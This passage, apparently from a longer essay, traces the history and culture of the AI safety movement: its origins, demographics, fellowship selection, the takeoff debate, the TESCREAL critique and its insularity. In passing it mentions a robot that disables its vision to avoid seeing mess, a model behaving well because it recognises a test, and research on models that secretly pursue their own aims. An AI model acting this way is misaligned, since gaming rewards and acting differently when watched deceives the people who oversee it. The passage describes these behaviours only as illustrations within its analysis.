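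Carroll's evidence for a link to longtermism is also weak. Carroll mostly points to resemblances and to a few people who favour larger families for the gifted, and doesn't trace how the idea got from the fans of the 1940s to the philosophers of the 2010s. Pournelle is the closest to a documented connection, since he helped run the L5 Society and Yudkowsky grew up on one of his books, but that book was a collection of science columns, not the novel *Lucifer's Hammer*. Carroll cites Bostrom's 2002 paper as an example of the fear that less intelligent people will outbreed the rest. Bostrom does list this possibility, but he notes that IQ scores had been rising and treats the danger as unlikely.

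The two groups also differed in what they believed about ability. Slans are born with theirs, whereas Yudkowsky expected people to move up his scale by reading, and he started LessWrong because he thought reasoning could be taught. The community may also be less obsessed with intelligence than its members think. In the 2024 surveys of alignment researchers and effective altruists, respondents guessed that their communities valued high intelligence about two and a half times as much as they actually did.

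### Whether it affects the research

In the survey of alignment researchers, women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were more likely to want other disciplines involved, and slightly less likely to think that a researcher needs a background in computing, mathematics or engineering. But men outnumbered women nearly nine to one, so the sample of 125 included only about a dozen women, and two or three different answers could have changed the results.

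A larger sample shows the same pattern. Among 719 people who applied to MATS in 2024 and gave their gender, the subject that leaned most towards men was mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. AI governance leaned most towards women, and cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together, also attracted relatively more women. Much of this difference could come from what applicants had studied, because men are the majority in physics and software and women in the humanities. Recruiting more political scientists would probably bring in both more women and more governance research.

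Political values also seem to matter. In the alignment survey, how much a person valued liberty was the best single predictor of whether they supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Alignment researchers valued liberty more than effective altruists did, but more than 60% of the researchers still supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown.

None of this shows what the field would have worked on with different people in it, because the differences are in stated interests and opinions, and funders and senior researchers also strongly influence what work gets done.

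### Attempts to widen the intake

The space movement made an early attempt to attract women and Black people. Nichelle Nichols, a Black actress who played an officer on *Star Trek*, helped NASA recruit them and appeared in its advertisements without pay. By 1984 she was also on the board of the L5 Society, but Michaud doesn't say whether this made the society's membership more diverse.

Some AI safety programmes aim at particular groups. Athena was set up to find research mentors for women entering alignment, and the ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers. MATS has instead changed how it selects from all applicants. Until 2026, each mentor's team reviewed its own applicants. For the summer 2026 intake, MATS reviewed about 2,200 applications centrally, with some personal information hidden. It used a language model to screen out clearly unqualified applicants and score the rest.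 About 600 applicants went forward to the mentors, and about 120 received offers.

The results by gender hardly changed. In 2026, 8.3% of the men and 7.0% of the women met the mentors' standard, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the last four intakes, the figures were 8.2% for men and 7.8% for women. Hiding names therefore had little imbalance to correct at this stage, and most of the gender gap must arise earlier, in who studies the relevant subjects, hears about the programme and decides to apply.

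That earlier gap is shrinking. Women's share of MATS applicants rose from 24% to 27%, 29% and then 31% over the same four intakes. Their share of those who met the standard went from 30% to 21%, 31% and 28%, which is too erratic to call a trend. MATS can't tell whether its own efforts caused the change in applicants. In effective altruism, too, women make up a larger share of people who joined recently than of those who joined early. But women's share of all its survey respondents fell from 29% in 2022 to 26% in 2024, so some of the newer women may be leaving or not answering surveys.

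The new scoring may also make it harder for people from other disciplines to get into MATS. On the track for experimental research, half of an applicant's score depends on research skills, and MATS multiplies that half by 0.6 if the applicant's experience is far from the work. If a biologist and a machine learning student both earned full marks for research, the biologist would lose 20 points out of 100 to this adjustment. This is reasonable for a short fellowship in which people need to be productive quickly, but it works against the more multidisciplinary field that more than half of alignment researchers in the 2024 survey wanted.

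## The assumptions that came with them and how far they explain AI safety

Most people in AI safety no longer come from these groups, but a field can keep its founders' assumptions for a long time. Five such assumptions recur in the seven cases: AI will overtake people suddenly, most of what is at stake lies in a future spread through space, theory can make a machine safe before anyone builds it, a few able people matter more than governments, and powerful technology will come and should come.

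| Case | Sudden takeoff | Future in space | Theory first | Able few over governments | Technology will and should come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L5 Society | No | Central | Yes | Mixed, since it needed NASA | Yes |
| Drexler and Foresight | Fast, but not one machine | Yes | Central | Wanted democracies to lead | Yes, with defences |
| Extropians | Disputed | Yes | Somewhat | Strongly | Central |
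| Yudkowsky and SL4 | Central | In the background | Yes | Strongly | At first, later only if safe |
| Bostrom and Oxford | A serious possibility | Central to the ethics | Yes | No | Yes, in the right order |
| Summit and donors | Disputed | Important to Musk | Little | Strongly | Central |
| LessWrong | Yudkowsky for, Hanson against | In the background | Central | Strongly | Only if safe |

These are rough judgements about what was typical, and every group had dissenters. The oldest group lacked the assumption that is specifically about AI.

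### Sudden takeoff and the debate of 2008

I. J. Good wrote of an "explosion" in machine intelligence in 1959, before any of these groups existed. Yudkowsky brought the idea to the Extropians in 1996, and it later shaped the Singularity Institute's priorities. If a program could go from harmless to unstoppable within days, nobody would have time to learn from mistakes or pass a law. The safety work would therefore have to come first, and a small group might have to do all of it.

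Robin Hanson disputed this on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, arguing from economic history. The world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of that size would make it double every few weeks or months, so Hanson expected enormous change too. But he didn't expect one project to capture the gains, because earlier advances had spread through trade, copying and people changing jobs.

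Yudkowsky answered that none of those earlier jumps had changed the human brain, which did all the inventing. An AI that improved its own design would also improve its ability to make further improvements. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to 0.9 others on average, the process dies out after about ten improvements, but if each leads to 1.1, it keeps growing until something else limits it.

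They also disagreed about what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought it was mostly knowing many things, and that this knowledge takes time to build up and can be bought by one developer from another. He admired Douglas Lenat, who had spent more than twenty years after EURISKO entering common-sense facts into a program called Cyc. Yudkowsky thought a few insights into the right design could matter far more, so a small team might overtake everyone.

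Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it again in person in 2011, and neither persuaded the other. Language models have since given some support to both views. The models learned from huge amounts of human writing, and several companies have stayed close to one another in capability, much as Hanson would have expected. But one fairly simple design learned to write, program and do mathematics without anyone entering the facts by hand, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

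People still take the idea of a fast takeoff seriously. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes one that takes months at a large company rather than days in a basement. AI already speeds up AI research, but nobody knows whether each gain will lead to more than one further gain.

### A future spread through space

The L5 Society was the first of these groups to place humanity's future in space. Bostrom later used that future to rank priorities, estimating how many lives would be wasted by delaying it. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Émile Torres cites a later figure from Bostrom of at least 10⁵⁸ digital people and compares it with the 1.3 billion people now in severe poverty. On those numbers, improving the odds of that future by one part in 10⁴⁸ would be worth ten billion lives, more than ending severe poverty.

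People in the field seldom need to argue from such tiny probabilities. The writer Ozy Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that those who worry about AI generally expect advanced AI long before 2100 and think the danger is considerable. But in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a discussion with Torres, Timnit Gebru recalls someone telling her more than ten years earlier that even a minute chance of extinction outweighed everything else, because so many people would live in the future. Both accounts could be right, since people have come to expect advanced AI much sooner.

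The case for AI safety research now depends little on assumptions about space, as a rough calculation shows. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2024 project that brought together forecasters who were worried about AI and forecasters who were not. By the end, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. If such a catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive today, that probability would amount to nearly ten million expected deaths. Someone who cared nothing for future generations could still think this risk worth a good deal of research.

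The hope of settling space has lasted. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as saying that if enough people survived a nuclear war, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". In court in 2026, Elon Musk was still describing Mars as insurance.

### Theory before the machine

Gerard O'Neill calculated how to build space colonies that nobody could yet build, and Drexler turned this approach into a general method called exploratory engineering. In AI, the approach led to work on decision theory and the mathematics of programs that rewrite themselves. These subjects suited a group that feared it would get no second chance. They also required no laboratory, which helped because the group had little money.

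In 2016 researchers at Google and elsewhere published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned the subject towards experiments. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because this is the quickest way across the room. Another is a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and learns to switch off its vision. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, connect such problems with the older thought experiments. Bostrom's paperclip machine, like the robot that breaks the vase, destroys things its goal leaves out, though on a much larger scale.

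Researchers can now test the systems they worry about, but they still need theory to reason about situations that no test has reached. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that most AI research has to show what a system can do, while safety research has to show what it will never do. Aircraft designers face a similar task and aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but they have long accident records and well-understood causes of failure. Safety researchers have neither, and a model might behave well because it recognises the test.

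*Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about the field's overall strategy. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that summarises the interviews, the experts said the field's mistakes included relying too heavily on abstract argument and neglecting policy.

### Able people and governments

Science fiction fans of the 1940s already thought of themselves as unusually far-sighted. The L5 Society's campaign against the Moon treaty added a distrust of governments, though the society also wanted public money. These attitudes encouraged people to look for a few brilliant recruits and private donors. They also left the Singularity Institute with little to say about law.

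Distrust of governments has faded most. In 1999 Yudkowsky was prepared to move programmers abroad to escape inconvenient laws, but now he wants an international treaty. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Campaigners also hold street protests, including one called Stop the AI Race, where the founder of PauseAI's US branch spoke.

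The belief in a few able people has lasted better. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a technical community raised the alarm before building a coalition broad enough to turn public anger into political action. The movement had spent years looking for exceptional mathematicians, so it had little practice at building such a coalition. Passing a law requires many ordinary voters and people who can explain the problem to them.

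### Technology that will come, and should

Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Drexler argued in 1986 that bans would fail. The assumption that AI was desirable and unstoppable led people to work on making it safe, or on building it before somebody worse did. For decades hardly anyone in these groups worked on stopping it.

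People who want a treaty against superintelligence no longer assume it is bound to come, since a treaty makes sense only if governments can prevent it. Most of them still think superintelligence would be good eventually, if someone learned to make it safe. The investor Marc Andreessen still holds both parts of the old assumption and calls developing AI a moral obligation. Torres argues that Andreessen and Yudkowsky want much the same future and differ mainly on the odds of surviving to see it.

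### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in AI. She founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after Google dismissed her. Torres is a philosopher who belonged to the longtermist movement for years before turning against it. While writing a paper together, they found they had to list several ideologies after almost every name, so Torres proposed the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In his manifesto for modern cosmism, Ben Goertzel looks forward to people merging with machines and re-engineering the universe.

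The human rights consultant Anuja Jaiswal summarises their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025). The argument has seven main premises:

- Transhumanism grew out of twentieth-century eugenics, and the other ideologies are closely tied to transhumanism.
- Many of the same people belong to several of these movements.
- The movements share a hope of utopia and a fear of apocalypse, and expect AGI to bring one or the other.
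- The eugenicists' prejudices survive in them, especially the preoccupation with IQ.
- Billionaires who share the vision have put tens of billions of dollars behind it, and this drives the race to build AGI.
- Nobody can design proper tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, so AGI cannot be safe, and the attempt to build it already harms workers, marginalised groups and the environment.
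- Warnings about extinction let companies pose as humanity's protectors and avoid responsibility for those harms.

Gebru and Torres conclude that engineers should build systems with well-defined purposes instead. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* adds that the language of safety and "benefiting humanity" helps the companies evade accountability.

The history supports the premise that membership overlapped. Drexler, Bostrom, More and Yudkowsky all spoke at the first Singularity Summit, for example. James Hughes, who helped run the World Transhumanist Association, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, nevertheless accused Gebru and Torres of thinking like conspiracy theorists. The accusation is unfair, because people can spread ideas through public conferences and open mailing lists without conspiring. Hughes and Sennesh were still contesting the TESCREAL acronym two years later,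 on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025).

Hughes and Sennesh are more convincing when they say that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing that the acronym obscures. Hughes himself is a democratic socialist who spent years arguing with libertarian transhumanists. Torres calls anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies a "TESCREAList", a definition too loose to show what a person believes.

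Brennan accepts that the movements share assumptions and compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything, though a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in elections and free speech. A word for what Andreessen and Yudkowsky have in common could help an outsider follow an argument between them. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a debate as the beliefs of everybody in it. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman.

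The claim about money explains the start of the race better than its present scale. DeepMind and OpenAI both had founders and backers with ideas from these circles. But Microsoft and Google can expect large profits from AI, as Torres acknowledges, and that gives them a reason to build it that doesn't depend on Extropian ideas.

The premise about testing is the strongest, and it doesn't depend on where anyone's ideas came from. Navaie also thinks that no finite set of tests can establish the safety of a general-purpose system, though he concludes only that researchers should keep records others can check. In 2019 Drexler, whom the genealogy would put near the centre of the bundle, recommended AI services with limited tasks. His engineering advice is similar to Gebru's, although their views of the future are almost opposite.

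Torres also fears that people promised a utopia will excuse terrible things on the way to it, as some political movements did in the twentieth century. Brennan replies that analytic moral philosophy is full of repugnant thought experiments and that Torres gives little evidence of anyone acting on these. Brennan adds that Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, and that it is hard to see how anyone could enforce one without threatening force.

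Brennan is less clear about what the two sides ultimately disagree on. At one point Brennan says they disagree about facts, mainly how likely AI is to cause extinction, but near the end says the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The first explanation is more useful, because people with very different ideas of utopia could still agree to prevent a disaster they both thought likely.

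Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric in California, made an earlier version of the criticism on his blog in 2007. He argued that transhumanists turned practical questions about research and medicine into promises of superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance, which he compared to the traditional attributes of God. He thought this distracted people from the politics of real technologies, such as who pays for them, who benefits and who bears the risks. Carrico wrote before DeepMind or OpenAI existed, so he was criticising a small subculture, while Gebru and Torres apply a similar criticism to some of the richest companies in the world.

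### How the field spreads its ideas

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, wanted to know how such a speculative subject had gained influence so quickly. She and four colleagues published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in 2024. They started with the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried until his exchange collapsed in 2022. They then examined web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed also interviewed people in the field.

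They found that several overlapping communities had become one, with its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job at an AI company to reduce the danger. In her spare time she reads safety research on those same forums. She eventually realises that the people who shaped her career are also advising journalists and governments.

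In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says that the AI safety community was fairly small when the research began in 2022 but had a great deal of money. Its members came mostly from computing, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. She found most of them earnest. Many seemed to be looking above all for people they could talk to about the subject without embarrassment. Earlier members had found such people on the Extropians list.

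Ahmed thinks the community uses philanthropies and think tanks as they were designed to be used, and so hasn't corrupted them. Her main complaint is that the community assumes companies will keep putting AI everywhere and seldom asks where people could do without it. She also wants its leading figures to say publicly what society would lose if they were wrong.

The study is more convincing about how ideas spread than about how unified the community is. Researchers who start with one donor's grants will find people who are connected to one another. Economists and climate scientists also have their own funders, canonical books and career paths, so these don't make a field unreliable, and it matters more whether outsiders check its work.

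Ahmed has since looked at how the ideas spread through the media. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that philanthropists sympathetic to AI safety pay for journalists' fellowships in major newsrooms. She also says that in recent years about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's list of the most influential people in AI came from AI safety. She worries that readers may mistake their views for the consensus among AI researchers.

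### The charge of insularity

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar complaint, and Transformer is closer to the field. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. Many safety researchers depend on Coefficient Giving or a few similar funders. They often live in the same few cities, where their friends and partners work for one another's organisations or for the AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests the companies' models, has hired people from those companies and people connected to the funders.

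The field also publishes much of its work on LessWrong and the more selective Alignment Forum rather than in journals. Even people who work on alignment professionally can't join the Alignment Forum until existing members trust them. The Extropians list was more open. The forum is closer to Yudkowsky's 1999 list for Singularitarians, where he approved each new member.

Academics helped cause this isolation. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says that until quite recently most of them regarded alignment as "very fringe". Speed is another reason. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that three months in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere, and even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. But Krueger also heard weaker excuses from researchers outside universities, such as that they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper or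 already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

Isolation has drawbacks. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. In 2025 a group of researchers compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with research on ape language fifty years earlier. The ape researchers hoped their animals could talk, and they read too much into the animals' signs. The critics fear that safety researchers who expect AI to go rogue will make the same mistake, especially since many of them know one another. The critics still take scheming seriously and want better experiments.

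Navaie tried to measure how often outsiders check alignment research. None of the ten papers in his pilot study cited an independent replication, an outside audit or a test by an external team. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie coded all ten himself and did not code any ordinary machine learning papers for comparison, so the result doesn't show that alignment research is checked less often than research in neighbouring fields. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations.

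### Whether an origin counts against a belief

Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed correlation and regression. Researchers now use both to detect discrimination in hiring software. People accept regression despite Galton's views because anyone can check that it works.

The origin of a belief counts against it if people would have come to hold it whether or not it was true. Suppose a hundred people agree that AI may kill everyone. If they worked this out separately, their agreement is considerable evidence. If they joined a group because they already thought so, or all learned it from the same three books, their agreement adds little to the arguments themselves. Ahmed's findings are therefore a good reason to give little weight to how many AI safety researchers are worried about AI, but they don't show that any of the arguments is wrong.

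The same test applies to the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces the rhetoric of Gebru and Torres to early and mid-twentieth-century arguments about determinism and Christian ideas of the end of history. Even if that account is accurate, it doesn't make Gebru and Torres wrong about data workers or biased software.

### Present harms and extinction

Origins explain much more about what people chose to work on. According to Roytburg and Miller, AI safety grew from the ideas of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, while AI ethics, which studies harms such as bias, drew on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. For example, a program might screen job applications after learning from the CVs of mostly white men from elite universities. Someone trained in AI ethics would ask whom it will reject, while someone from SL4 would ask what a far more capable program would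 do with a badly specified goal. Both questions are reasonable, but a person's background affects which one comes to mind first.

Critics say that worry about extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. This can't explain why the founders chose to focus on extinction, because in 2000 very few AI systems were deciding who got a job or whom the police arrested. The criticism is more serious today, but safety had not crowded out ethics at the twelve conferences that Roytburg and Miller studied. They filtered 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both.

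The two groups seldom worked together. About 83% of collaborations were within one group, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. But the division was less complete than these figures suggest, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had some involvement with both subjects, though a single keyword could be enough to count as involvement.

Ahmed says that work based on the prospect of AGI gets far more funding than work on everyday harms. This diverts money from everyday harms only if the donors would otherwise have funded that work. Jaan Tallinn gave money because Yudkowsky's essays had alarmed him about AI, and there is no particular reason to think he would have funded research on biased hiring instead. Legislators have limited time and can pass only so many laws, so the charge of distraction is more plausible for politics than for philanthropy.

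The two camps could also share some of the work. Ethicists who want companies to explain automated decisions and safety researchers who want to see inside neural networks both need ways to understand opaque systems. A law requiring companies to let outsiders test their models could help with the harms that each camp worries about.

Priorities depend heavily on how likely extinction is, and argument has done little to settle this. In the 2024 forecasting project, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the question, and their median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried forecasters spent a median of 31 hours, and theirs fell from 25% to 20%. The final estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the disagreement, so both groups' backgrounds may affect how they weigh the same arguments.

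Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are harder for the critics to explain. Both helped create modern neural networks and neither came from these groups, but both now warn that AI could cause human extinction. Gebru attributes this partly to people they knew, saying that Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark and pointing out that Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. But ChatGPT also alarmed people who had been sceptical, as Ahmed observes, and Hinton and Bengio understood the technology well enough to be surprised by it themselves. The older groups probably explain why the arguments were already available better than why the two men became worried.
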